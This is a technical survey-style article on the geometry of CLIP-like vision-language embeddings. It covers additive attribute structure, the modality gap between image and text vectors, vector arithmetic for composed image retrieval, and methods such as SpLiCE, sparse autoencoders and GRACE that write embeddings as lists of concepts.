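so comparing the image with the two vectors separately is nearly the same as comparing it with their sum. Good accuracy means that a classifier can read the colour without knowing the object, and the object without knowing the colour. The interaction component could still be large.

### Why generalising might require a sum

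Uselis and colleagues approached the matter from the other side. They asked what a model's embeddings must look like if a classifier can learn attributes from some combinations and recognise them in all the others. In their set-up, the encoder stays fixed, and a linear classifier for each attribute learns from a permitted set of combinations. They set three requirements:

- *Divisibility*: the classifiers must leave room for every combination, so that some vector would count as both "blue" and "bus".
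- *Transferability*: after training on any permitted set, the classifiers must label every combination correctly, including those they haven't seen.
- *Stability*: classifiers trained on different permitted sets must give exactly the same probabilities for every input.

Their theorem covers attributes with two values each. If all three requirements hold, every embedding is exactly a sum with one vector per attribute, and the steps for different attributes are perpendicular:

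(red − blue) · (car − bus) = 0

For k attributes, the theorem holds under either of two rules about the permitted sets. The first rule permits every set that contains one more than half of the combinations. Under the second, each set has a starting combination and k others that each differ from it in one attribute.

The two-by-two grid illustrates the proof. Under both rules, each permitted set contains three of the four combinations. One such set contains the red car, the red bus and the blue car. Gradient descent on the usual classification loss approaches the boundary between red and blue with the widest margin, and the examples nearest the boundary determine its position. The blue car is the only blue example, so it must be one of these. Each of the other combinations is the only example of its colour in another permitted set. Stability requires all the sets to give the same boundary,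 so all four embeddings lie at the edge of the margin, with the red ones on one side and the blue ones on the other.

Changing a car to a bus therefore moves the embedding parallel to the colour boundary. The shortest path across the margin is perpendicular to that boundary and has to start from each lone example. Since the object classifier must also work, the red car has to lie directly opposite the blue car, and the red bus directly opposite the blue bus. The colour step is then the same for both objects and perpendicular to the object step, so the four points form a rectangle.

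The converse also holds in this setting: sums with perpendicular steps are enough to meet the requirements.

The additive structure depends largely on stability, because otherwise an embedding can move within its region without changing any labels. Uselis and colleagues constructed examples in which linear classifiers labelled every combination correctly while R² was as low as 0.32.

Exact stability, which they call an idealisation, is also unrealistic. The theorem concerns classifiers retrained on many different sets of combinations, but developers train the encoder of a model like CLIP once, on one dataset. A model can therefore generalise well in practice without having exactly additive embeddings. The next step was to measure how close real models come to the ideal case.

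### Measuring trained models

Uselis and colleagues examined nearly thirty models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. SigLIP is a dual encoder like CLIP but with a different loss, and the DINO models learn from images alone. The three main datasets contain one image for every combination of their attributes:

| Dataset | Content | Attributes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUG-Animal | Computer-generated animals | 4, including background and texture | 39,168 |
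| dSprites | Simple coloured shapes | 6, including size and position | 180,000 |
| MPI3D | Photographs of objects in a controlled scene | 7, including shape and camera height | 64,800 |

Before computing R², they trained linear probes for the attributes and kept only the directions that the probes used, which discards information about anything else. They then whitened the space, rescaling it so that every remaining direction had the same variance.

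Whitening prevents one prominent attribute from dominating the score, as the object did in the two-by-two grid. In one of the paper's illustrations, R² was 0.991 even though the embeddings contained no information about the second attribute. Whitening lowered it to 0.564.

The trained models had an R² of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. CLIP's architecture with random weights scored between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the dataset, and lower than the trained models on every dataset. So the additive pattern explains about half of the variance in the part of the embedding that linear probes can read, after rescaling. The share of the complete embedding could be quite different.

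Unstructured vectors would score close to zero on grids this large. The untrained network's score therefore reflects regularities in the images, which even random weights partly preserve. Training raises the score by an amount that depends on the dataset.

These images each show one main object. For scenes with several objects, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that a sum with one part per object explains 75% to 84% of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings.

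### Are the directions perpendicular?

Uselis and colleagues got the direction for a value such as "red" by subtracting the average for all colours from its vector. They found an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.53 to 0.55 between directions for the same attribute and 0.09 to 0.12 between directions for different attributes.

The figure for values of the same attribute compares the direction of "red" with the direction of "green". It doesn't test whether the step from blue to red is the same for cars and buses. The figure also depends on how many values the attribute has. An attribute with two values always scores 1, because the two vectors are exact opposites after the subtraction, and one with three evenly spread values always scores 0.5. Six of the 17 attributes in the main datasets have only two or three values.

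The researchers also tested 80 adjectives and 80 nouns from ImageNet-AO, whose labels combine one of each. For one CLIP model, the average similarity was 0.10 between nouns and 0.14 between adjectives, not far above the 0.07 between adjectives and nouns.

The comparison across attributes is better evidence. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so low overlap alone is not surprising. But the untrained network's directions overlapped much more, averaging 0.32 on the main datasets and 0.49 on ImageNet-AO, so training evidently reduces the overlap.

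That doesn't confirm the theorem's explanation. A parallelogram with all four corners on a sphere is always a rectangle, so nearly additive embeddings should have nearly perpendicular steps whether or not their classifiers are stable.

The vectors for the values of one attribute often lie on a simple curve. In one CLIP-style model, the vectors for different sizes in dSprites lay close to a line, while those for different orientations followed a curve in two dimensions. An additive decomposition allows this because it gives each value its own vector. The step from small to medium can therefore differ from the step from medium to large, even if each step is the same for every shape.

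### The variance that sums don't explain

In ordinary photographs, part of the unexplained variance comes from content the labels leave out, such as the road behind a car. The main datasets in the survey largely rule this out because they have exactly one image for each combination of attributes. Any variance the sum doesn't explain in those datasets counts as interaction between the listed attributes.

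Size may interact with colour, for example, because a large shape shows more of its colour than a small one, so changing the colour may move its embedding further. Size may also interact with background, since a larger animal hides more of it. Uselis and colleagues found that the PUG-Animal images that best fitted the sum in one SigLIP model were mostly clean scenes in which the animal, its size and its texture were easy to see.

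They also found that the unexplained variance was spread over many directions, not concentrated in a few, and concluded that it had no particular structure. However, they ran this check after whitening, which gives every direction the same variance. If the sum leaves half of the total variance unexplained, that half must be spread over at least half of the directions, whatever its cause. Many small but systematic interactions would look much like noise in this check.

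The labelling results suggest that interactions can help or hurt labelling. Removing them from the captions improved the labels on MIT-States but made the labels for whole pairs worse on UT-Zappos.

### Additive models generalise better, but why?

Uselis and colleagues also tested whether models with more additive embeddings generalise better. They trained linear probes on a tenth of the combinations in each dataset and measured accuracy on the combinations the probes hadn't seen. Models with a higher R² tended to have higher accuracy on all three datasets, and the untrained network had a low R² and low accuracy. The relationship held when they varied the share of combinations used for training from 0.1% to 99.9%, though it flattened where most models had close to perfect accuracy.

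We would expect this if additive structure helps a model generalise. But a larger model with better training data may also recognise shapes and textures more reliably, which could raise both scores without one causing the other. The models are also not independent, since many belong to the same family and share training data or methods.

The two measurements also overlap, because the same probes determine both accuracy and which directions count towards R². If a model represents an attribute poorly, its probes will pick out noisy directions, and both scores will be lower.

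Additive structure can also appear without explicit pressure to generalise to new combinations. Uselis and colleagues optimised sets of vectors directly, with no images or encoder, so that linear classifiers could read every attribute. R² was still at least 0.7 in most settings. The structure may therefore be a by-product of making attributes easy to read.

A more direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without a penalty on the interaction component, then compare their accuracy on unseen combinations. If the penalty raised R² but left accuracy unchanged, the correlation across existing models would probably come from something else they share.

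## What happens when text vectors are added to image vectors?

Most of the sums in the last section combined captions with captions or photographs with photographs. The blue car query adds text vectors to an image vector, and in CLIP these two kinds of vector lie in separate regions of the embedding space.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 COCO photographs and their captions with CLIP and found that the image and caption embeddings occupy completely separate regions of the space. They called this separation the *modality gap* (a modality is a kind of input, such as images or text). The average image embedding and the average caption embedding were 0.82 apart, in a space where every embedding has length 1. Models that pair text with video or medical images have a similar gap.

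Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, measured an average distance of 1.18 between a COCO photograph and its own caption, or a cosine similarity of about 0.30. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.47 between pairs of photographs. So CLIP typically puts a photograph closer to an unrelated photograph than to its own caption. Ordinary text search still works because it ranks only images, all of which are on the other side of the gap between text and image vectors.

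### Where the gap comes from

The gap exists before training. Liang and colleagues found that a network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, the average cosine between two photographs was 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights produce different cones, even from the same inputs.

The contrastive loss then does little to merge the cones during training, because it depends only on differences between scores. A vector that raises all the scores equally has no effect on it. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, moving the image and caption embeddings towards each other even increased the loss, while at higher temperatures, closing the gap reduced it. Liang and colleagues also trained a model that started with a gap of only 0.04, and the gap grew to 0.75.

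In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) trained two image encoders, with no text, on pairs of identical images. Both sets of embeddings started in the same region. After training, a linear classifier identified which encoder had produced an embedding with 100% accuracy, although the centres of the two sets were still close together. The contrastive loss can therefore separate two sets of embeddings even without different modalities or mismatched pairs. The gap closed when they used CLIP with only three dimensions.

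A theorem in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025) also suggests that better training alone wouldn't remove the gap. It applies when every matching pair has a positive dot product and every mismatched pair a negative one, which real models don't fully achieve. If there are at least d + 2 pairs in d dimensions, some flat boundary has all the images on one side and all but at most d of the texts on the other.

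Other researchers attribute the gap more to the data. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) identifies the main cause as an information imbalance, since a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews these proposals and concludes that the mechanism is still not understood.

### Is the gap the same for every pair?

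The effect on arithmetic depends on whether the gap is a constant offset, meaning that the same vector separates every caption from its image. To test this, Zhang and colleagues subtracted each caption's embedding from its image's embedding and compared the differences with their overall average. The cosine similarity was 0.70 for individual pairs and 0.94 when they first averaged the differences within each class of object. They concluded that a constant vector approximates the gap well, particularly for classes.

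The approximation is rough for individual pairs, because the part of the difference that varies from pair to pair is about as long as the constant part. A typical difference has a length of 1.18 and a cosine of 0.70 with the average gap, so it extends about 0.83 along that gap and 0.84 in other directions.

Some evidence for a constant gap doesn't test individual pairs. *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* (2024) models each difference as a constant vector plus random noise, and supports the constant part with averages over random groups of 100 pairs. Averaging 100 independent deviations shrinks them to about a tenth of their size, so these averages would look constant even if individual pairs varied a lot. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) also treats the gap as constant, after finding almost no variance between pairs. But a constant distance doesn't imply a constant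 vector. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the length of the difference had a standard deviation of only 0.03, while its direction varied much more.

The varying part may also be more than noise. *UOT-Gap* (2026) links the gap to content that only one modality contains, such as visual details the caption omits or abstract ideas the picture can't show. This content would differ from one image or caption to the next, so subtracting a single vector couldn't remove it.

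### What cancels and what stays

We can write each embedding as a sum of three parts:

image embedding = s(image) + b_image + r(image)

text embedding = s(text) + b_text + r(text)

Here s is the content that images and texts share, b is a constant offset for each modality, and r is anything else that is specific to the modality and varies with the input. With λ = 1, the blue car query becomes

image + "red" − "blue" = s(image) + s(red) − s(blue) + b_image + r(image) + r(red) − r(blue)

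The query adds one text vector and subtracts another, so the text offset b_text cancels. The image offset remains, as it does in the embedding of a real image.

Many systems instead add one caption that describes the change, such as "is not blue but red". Then nothing cancels the text offset:

image + caption = s(image) + s(caption) + b_image + b_text + r(image) + r(caption)

No real image contains b_text, so this query lies outside the region of image embeddings. It can still retrieve the right image.

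To see this in the toy space, add two coordinates after "car", "blue" and "red". Every image has a 1 in the fourth coordinate and a 0 in the fifth, and every text has the reverse. Suppose too that the text encoder handles the caption perfectly and gives it the content (0, −1, 1). The two queries are then

- with the difference "red" − "blue": (0.70, −0.30, 1.10, 1, 0)
- with the caption: (0.70, −0.30, 1.10, 1, 1)

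| Query | Red car | Red hydrant | Original blue car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image + difference | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Image + caption | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

The leftover text offset lowers every cosine by about 14% and leaves the order unchanged. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* proves more generally that removing the modality-specific part of a query can't change the ranking if that part has the same dot product with every candidate. If the dot products differ, two candidates swap places only when the wrong candidate's advantage from the modality-specific part is larger than the right candidate's advantage from the content.

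Cancelling the offset between image and text embeddings matters more when a network has to process the vector. In *DeltaEdit*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a network to edit faces using only CLIP's image embeddings, then gave it text embeddings instead. It produced an average face that fitted the text, whatever face they started from. They then trained it on differences between two image embeddings and gave it differences between two text embeddings, such as "face with yellow hair" minus "face". These edits kept the person's other features, which supports the idea that the two kinds of difference match. The paper's only direct evidence for the match is a two-dimensional plot.

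SIMAT also uses differences between texts, so a constant offset can't explain why CLIP needed λ = 3 on it. Yet Fahim and colleagues raised the SIMAT score at λ = 1 with training that shrank the gap. They compressed CLIP's embeddings to 128 numbers and fine-tuned the model on COCO, either with the usual loss or with extra terms that pull matching pairs together and spread the embeddings out.

| Training loss | Distance between centres | SIMAT score |
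|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.66 | 36.0 |
| With pairs closer and each modality spread out | 0.08 | 42.2 |
| Same, with mismatched pairs also pushed apart | 0.13–0.14 | 42.5 |

The smallest gap didn't give the best score, so the gain more likely came from other effects of the extra terms, such as using more of the space's dimensions, than from removing the offset.

### Keeping only the shared directions

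In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues tried to separate the shared content from the rest. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each embedding as a weighted sum of only a few of them. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt embedding and the original.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each of six dual encoders, on a million images and captions from the web. Each autoencoder had eight directions for every coordinate of the embedding and could use 20 of them to describe each embedding. An ordinary sparse autoencoder often learns one direction for a concept in images and another for the same concept in text. To discourage this, the researchers added a small reward for describing an image and its caption with the same directions. In tests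 on artificial data with known directions, the reward helped the autoencoder find shared directions where they existed and did not create false ones.

Dhimoïla and colleagues then measured how strongly images and texts used each direction. They called a direction shared if images accounted for between 5% and 95% of its total use, measured by squared strength. Most directions were shared, including ones for objects, colours and actions.

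A few of the directions that only one modality used were very strong. The strongest text-only directions were nearly parallel, with an average cosine of 0.96, and never appeared together, so they behaved like slight variations of one constant offset. Many weaker directions corresponded to particular content, such as badly cropped pictures or captions full of names. This supports a middle position in the debate about the gap, that most of it is a nearly constant offset but a smaller part depends on the input.

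The test of the arithmetic used FashionIQ's clothing photographs and requested changes, such as "is not red but blue". The plain query added the caption's rebuilt embedding to the image's. The restricted query added only the caption's shared directions to the image's unchanged embedding.

Dhimoïla and colleagues also measured whether the queries looked like real image embeddings. For each query, they took the distance to its tenth-nearest target image, then found the cut-off distance that best separated queries from real images. They call the accuracy of this cut-off an *out-of-distribution score*. A score of 0.5 means that the cut-off can't separate the two groups, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

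The recall columns average Recall at 10 and Recall at 50:

| Model | Recall, caption alone | Recall, source image alone | Recall, plain sum | Recall, shared directions | Out-of-distribution, plain sum | Out-of-distribution, shared directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.499 | 0.567 | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.97 | 0.77 or 0.63 |
| CLIP-L | 0.536 | 0.630 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.610 | 0.647 | 0.788 | 0.790 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
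| OpenCLIP-L | 0.630 | 0.669 | 0.818 | 0.820 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| SigLIP | 0.601 | 0.686 | 0.794 | 0.812 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.611 | 0.683 | 0.787 | 0.798 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The paper gives a score of 0.77 for the restricted CLIP queries in its main text but 0.63 in its appendix. The other models' scores are the same in both.

In every model, adding the caption vector to the image vector gave clearly higher recall than using either alone, so the sum combined information from both. These recall figures are much higher than others on FashionIQ because each search covered a batch of 256 images, not the full gallery, so they can't be compared with LinCIR's 45.11% in the top ten. Random guessing within a batch would score about 0.12.

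FashionIQ is also a fairly lenient test. In *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval*, Psomas, Retsinas and colleagues (2025) criticise it for having few wrong answers that are hard to rule out and for including queries where the text alone identifies the target.

### Good retrieval from the wrong place

With SigLIP2, the simple classifier recognised plain queries 99% of the time, yet their average recall was 0.787. Restricting the caption to shared directions moved the queries much closer to real images but raised recall by only 0.011. A plain query can therefore retrieve well from a region with almost no real images, because the right image only has to be closer to it than the others are, so a successful search doesn't show that the sum is an embedding of the edited image.

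To claim that a sum represents the edited image, a researcher would need to show that it lies among real image embeddings and close to those of images with the right content. The first condition isn't enough by itself, because the embedding of the unedited source image also meets it, and that image doesn't contain the requested change.

*Composed Image Retrieval using Contrastive Learning and Task-oriented CLIP-based Features* (2023) found that being close to the right image doesn't guarantee good retrieval. On FashionIQ and CIRR, plain sums of CLIP's original embeddings had a higher average similarity to the target than queries from trained versions of the system did. Training improved retrieval by moving queries away from the wrong images.

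The restricted queries still scored between 0.61 and 0.77, so they were not fully realistic. One likely reason is that the old colour stays in the sum unless the caption's embedding has a negative amount of it, and text encoders may not represent "not red" that way. These results also don't directly test "red" minus "blue", where the constant text offset would cancel without a sparse autoencoder.

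Dhimoïla and colleagues point out that their results depend on the weight of the reward for shared directions. A weight that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large produces useless directions that are always active. They also worked with rebuilt embeddings, which lose information. On COCO, CLIP's original embeddings matched images and captions correctly 71% of the time in batches of 256, compared with 53% for the rebuilt ones. Removing the single-modality directions from both images and captions lowered the rebuilt embeddings' accuracy to 43%. On the web images used for training, the same removal lowered CLIP's accuracy by 12 points but had no effect on OpenCLIP-L's. This suggests that some of the removed directions were useful for matching, at least in CLIP, the smaller model. All six models are dual encoders, so the findings may not apply to models that process images and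 text together.

### Would subtracting the averages be enough?

Subtracting the average image embedding from every image embedding, and the average text embedding from every text embedding, also removes both constant offsets. This takes much less compute than using a sparse autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise 80 kinds of object from image embeddings, then tested it on captions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.68 on images and 0.54 on captions. Subtracting the averages raised the caption score to 0.62 and left the image score at 0.68.

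*TextME* (2026) relies on the same step to train a network on text alone and then use it on other kinds of input. The paper describes the centred embeddings as functionally equivalent. That may be true for some uses, but the two sets still have different distributions. Dhimoïla and colleagues compared several ways to close CLIP's gap. In this table, the last column is how well the nearest-neighbour test distinguished captions from images:

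| Method | Distance between centres | Linear classifier | Nearest-neighbour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtract each modality's average | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Remove the direction between the averages | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Keep only shared directions | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

After the subtraction, the caption and image centres coincide and a linear classifier separates the two groups no better than chance, but captions still lie at noticeably different distances from the nearest images. So the two usual measures of the gap, the distance between centres and linear separability, can both miss a gap that remains.

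In ordinary matching on the web images, subtracting the averages raised the share of correct matches by a mean of 1.0 point across the six models, while keeping only shared directions lowered it by a mean of 2.6 points. Dhimoïla and colleagues didn't report FashionIQ results with the averages subtracted, so it isn't clear whether the sparse autoencoder improves the arithmetic more than this simpler correction would.

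How much the correction helps depends on the task. In a gallery that contains both images and texts, the offset favours candidates of the same kind as the query, so it affects the ranking. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) reports that subtracting the averages significantly improved this kind of search and outperformed a newer model that needs 75 times as much computation. But a smaller gap isn't always better. Liang and colleagues found that moving CLIP's image and text embeddings closer together raised accuracy on satellite photographs from 54.1% to 56.5%, but on CIFAR10, a set of small everyday images, moving them further apart raised accuracy from 90.1% to 90.8%.

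Psomas and colleagues also subtract the averages, but they then calculate each candidate's similarity to the image and to the text separately and multiply the two, with a correction that penalises a large imbalance. A candidate therefore ranks highly only if it matches both, whereas with a vector sum, a very high similarity to one can make up for a low similarity to the other. The method also doesn't need a single vector to represent the edited image.

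## Can an image embedding be written as a list of named concepts?

We can also do the arithmetic in reverse, by starting with an image embedding and looking for a few words whose vectors add up to it. If CLIP's embeddings are roughly additive, the embedding of a photograph of a red car on a beach should be something like 0.4 × "car" + 0.3 × "beach" + 0.2 × "red". The ideal words method requires someone to choose a grid of attributes in advance, while this method has to pick a handful of words out of thousands.

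### How SpLiCE writes the list

The best-known method, SpLiCE, comes from Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. It requires no training.

The vocabulary contains the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs. CLIP's text encoder turns each entry into a vector. Bhalla and colleagues dropped near-duplicates and phrases whose vectors were close to the average of their two words' vectors.

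To reduce the modality gap, SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding from the image's embedding and the average word vector from each word vector, then rescales each result to length 1.

Let z be the centred image embedding, C the matrix whose columns are the centred word vectors, and w the list of 15,000 weights. SpLiCE solves

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\ \|Cw - z\|^2 + 2\lambda \|w\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the weighted sum and the image embedding. The second is 2λ times the sum of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. λ controls the length of the list, and the usual settings gave 5 to 20 words. Adding the average image embedding back to Cw and rescaling gives a reconstructed CLIP embedding.

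The weights can't be negative because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. CLIP also doesn't put opposites in opposite directions. Even after centring, the average cosine was 0.14 between antonyms and 0.61 between a word and the same word preceded by "not". A caption such as "is not red" may therefore remove very little red from a query.

Bhalla and colleagues give conditions under which a short list of concepts would reproduce an image embedding exactly. The image must contain few concepts, the embedding must contain nothing else, each concept must always contribute the same vector, and the image and text vectors for a concept must match. They don't claim that these conditions hold exactly. To test whether embeddings add, they placed two photographs in opposite corners of a blank image. The best weighted sum of the two separate embeddings had a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with the embedding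 of the combined image. That is well above the average of roughly 0.3 between photographs in this model, but far below the 1 that an exact match would give.

### What the list keeps

The lists often look sensible. One included the text on a sign in the photograph, and others included "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw". The lists can also expose problems in a dataset. In CIFAR100, a set of small labelled images, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". A manual check of 600 images found at least 70 women who were in swimwear or underwear, or partly undressed.

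Researchers measure what the lists lose by classifying images with the reconstructed embeddings. The first three rows of the table come from Bhalla and colleagues, who used 20 to 35 words per image. The other three come from *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), which used SpLiCE's default settings and a version of CLIP with an older image encoder.

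| Images | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech101) | 90% | 86% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 67% | 66% |
| Objects (VOC 2007) | 92% | 83% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 36.2% | 28.2% |
| 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 53.0% | 30.0% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 47.4% | 7.0% |

The loss of accuracy from writing an image embedding as a list of named concepts ranges from almost none to nearly all. The loss is greatest for fine distinctions, partly because few one- or two-word phrases identify a particular species. On ImageNet, adding the class names to the vocabulary improved SpLiCE's accuracy considerably.

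With 512 words per image, SpLiCE matched CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. This is weak evidence that the words are the right ones, because CLIP's embedding had only 512 coordinates in this test, and any vector that can be written as a non-negative weighted sum of the vocabulary's embeddings needs at most 512 of them.

Bhalla and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced the word vectors with 15,000 random vectors. The random vectors often reproduced the embedding about as closely, measured by cosine similarity, but the words were much better for classification. Their explanation is that CLIP's embeddings also contain things other than meaning, which words can't capture.

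That may be right, but the classification test favours reconstructions built from words. It compares the reconstruction, which is largely a sum of text embeddings, with captions such as "A photo of a dog", so a match is likely if "dog" is on the list. The result is therefore good evidence that SpLiCE picks relevant words, but weaker evidence that those words account for most of the embedding.

### Two lists for one photograph

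Most of the words SpLiCE selects are nouns. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that a noun can stand in for adjectives and other nouns, as "lemon" does for "yellow" and "fruit". A toy example shows that this can go wrong.

Suppose the centred embedding of a photograph of yellow plums is (0.7, 0.7), where the first coordinate stands for "yellow" and the second for "fruit". The vocabulary has four words: "yellow" (1, 0), "fruit" (0, 1), "lemon" (0.8, 0.6) and "banana" (0.6, 0.8).

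| Word list | Weighted sum | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 yellow + 0.7 fruit | (0.7, 0.7) | 1.4 |
| 0.5 lemon + 0.5 banana | (0.7, 0.7) | 1.0 |
| Half of each list | (0.7, 0.7) | 1.2 |

All three lists reproduce the photograph's embedding exactly, as does any other mixture of the first two. The penalty favours the smallest total weight, so SpLiCE would report "lemon" and "banana" for a photograph that contains neither. That choice comes from the fitting rule, since nothing in the embedding itself favours one list over another.

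The penalty is sometimes the same for two different lists, because the additive structure that makes such lists possible also lets different lists add up to the same embedding. If king − man + woman = queen holds exactly, then king + woman = queen + man, and the two lists have the same number of words and the same total weight.

This can happen in far more ways with a real vocabulary. With 15,000 vectors in 512 dimensions, there are at least 14,488 independent ways to change the weights without changing the sum, although the penalty and the ban on negative weights rule out most of them.

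### A list before and after training

The problem matters when someone interprets a change in the list as a change in the model. In *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) applied SpLiCE to prompt learning, which improves CLIP's classification by replacing the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned in training. The resulting prompt has no readable text, so they wrote its embedding as a list of words and compared that list with the one for the original prompt.

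With learned prompts, an average of 1.6 of the original top ten words stayed in the top ten across 11 datasets, and 6.8 fell below rank 100. For the class "Annual Crop Land" in a set of satellite photographs, "farmland" and "crops" dropped out and "defend" and "baseman" moved up. The learned prompts still raised accuracy on that dataset by 60.3 percentage points. "Baseman" also moved up for a class of lined textures, so it probably has little to do with crops.

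Kamiya and colleagues warn that correlated words can replace one another in the fit, so some of the turnover may come from the method rather than the training. One could estimate how much by moving the original embedding the same distance in random directions and counting how many of the top ten words remain. The top ten are also a small part of the description, since the learned prompts needed about 450 words to reach a cosine of 0.98.

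### Words that the vocabulary lacks

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* that a method with a fixed vocabulary will always have some error if its word vectors can't reproduce the true concept directions. The error is at least the size of this mismatch multiplied by a number that reflects how strongly the images vary along the weakest concept.

The theorem, though, allows negative weights and any number of words, and 15,000 word vectors almost certainly span all 512 dimensions. If they do, the mismatch is zero and the theorem sets no lower limit on the error, so SpLiCE's errors must come from its restriction to short lists with non-negative weights.

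A missing word can also make the list misleading without causing a large error, because related words take its place. For photographs of kimonos, SpLiCE often listed "doll", although all the pictures showed real people. Bhalla and colleagues see this as a bias in CLIP or its training captions. But "doll" could also have been listed because, as with "lemon" and "banana", it supplied a direction that no other available word matched as well.

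Replacing the LAION vocabulary with one of the same size from COCO's captions barely changed classification accuracy or cosine fit. This is reassuring for anyone using the reconstructed embeddings, but it doesn't show that the two vocabularies gave the same explanations.

### Letting the model supply the directions

A sparse autoencoder avoids the fixed vocabulary by learning its own directions, which people then have to name. But it has the same problem of multiple solutions. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) notes that many sets of directions can reconstruct the same embeddings equally well, and that small changes in the settings or the random starting point can produce very different sets.

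Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, measured how much an autoencoder's directions vary between training runs. They trained five autoencoders, each with 4,096 directions and a different random start, on the same SigLIP2 embeddings. When they matched the directions from each pair of runs as closely as possible, the average cosine was only 0.16.

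However, 512 of the directions accounted for about 99% of the total weight in the reconstructions. The 512 most-used directions in each run had an average cosine of 0.92. They typically stood for common content such as "red" or "two women", while the unstable directions included rare content such as yaks. The most-used directions also changed little when the training mixture went from five images per text to five texts per image.

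This is the best evidence here that such lists reflect something in the embeddings and not just chance in the fitting. But all the runs used the same kind of autoencoder, so they could all have the same bias, much as SpLiCE would return "lemon" and "banana" every time.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also found that almost all the weight was on directions active only for images or only for texts. Dhimoïla and colleagues found mostly shared directions, but they had rewarded their autoencoders for sharing. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because many of the single-modality directions were nearly perpendicular to the difference between images and texts. An autoencoder uses only the highest-scoring directions for each input, so a slightly higher score for images can be enough to make a direction appear only in images. Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for related pairs by multiplying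 how strongly an image direction and a text direction were active together by the cosine between them. This linked a direction for surfboards, for example, to several directions for captions about surfing.

Stronger assumptions can make the answer unique. Zhao and colleagues prove that their method finds the correct directions, apart from their order and sign, if the concepts vary independently across images and each has occasional extreme values. Concepts in photographs probably don't vary independently, since surfboards, for example, tend to appear with the sea.

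### Preserving similarities between images

*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) presents GRACE, a method that still uses named words but without reproducing each embedding exactly. GRACE computes the cosine similarity between an image or video and every word in the vocabulary. A small network scales each similarity by a number between 0 and 1, and a softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. A learned rotation moves the word vectors towards the image embeddings without changing the angles between words, and the reconstruction is the weighted sum of the rotated vectors.

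Unlike SpLiCE, which solves a new problem for each image, GRACE learns one procedure for all of them. If the rows of Z are the original embeddings in a batch and those of Z̃ are the reconstructions, one part of its loss is

$$\|\tilde{Z}\tilde{Z}^{\top} - ZZ^{\top}\|^2$$

Each entry of ZZᵀ is the cosine similarity between two images, so this term penalises reconstructions whose similarities to each other differ from those of the originals. A contrastive term brings each reconstruction closer to its own original than to the other originals. Further terms favour short lists, and similar lists for items in the same category.

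Peirone and colleagues tested GRACE on videos. In ConViS-Bench, people rated how similar 610 pairs of videos were in action, subjects, objects, location and order of events. In EgoMCQ, the task is to pick which of five clips matches a description, with the clips taken either from different videos or from the same video. Charades-Ego tests action recognition. The first column gives the average rank correlation with people's ratings, multiplied by 100, and the last gives mean average precision.

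| Method | Agreement with people | Right clip, different videos | Right clip, same video | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.7 | 84.9% | 37.6% | 31.3 |
| SpLiCE | 50.9 | 79.0% | 34.6% | 26.9 |
| GRACE | 56.3 | 81.4% | 35.4% | 26.0 |

GRACE's lists agreed with people better than SpLiCE's overall, though SpLiCE did better on objects. GRACE also preserved more of the original model's EgoMCQ predictions (77.9, against 70.4 for SpLiCE).

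Part of the apparent gain over the original model may come from the method of comparison. The original model's 51.7 comes from comparing each video with the other video's caption, while the two list methods compare the videos' word weights directly. When Peirone and colleagues also used captions to score GRACE's reconstructed embeddings, agreement fell to 41.5.

The vocabulary still affected agreement with people, which was 51.0 with 700 words, 52.3 with 414 words that GPT-5.4 suggested, and 56.3 with 2,139 words. Readable weights also traded off against a close fit. With the 700-word vocabulary, removing the rotation raised agreement to 53.9 but lowered the score for preserving predictions from 77.9 to 67.1.

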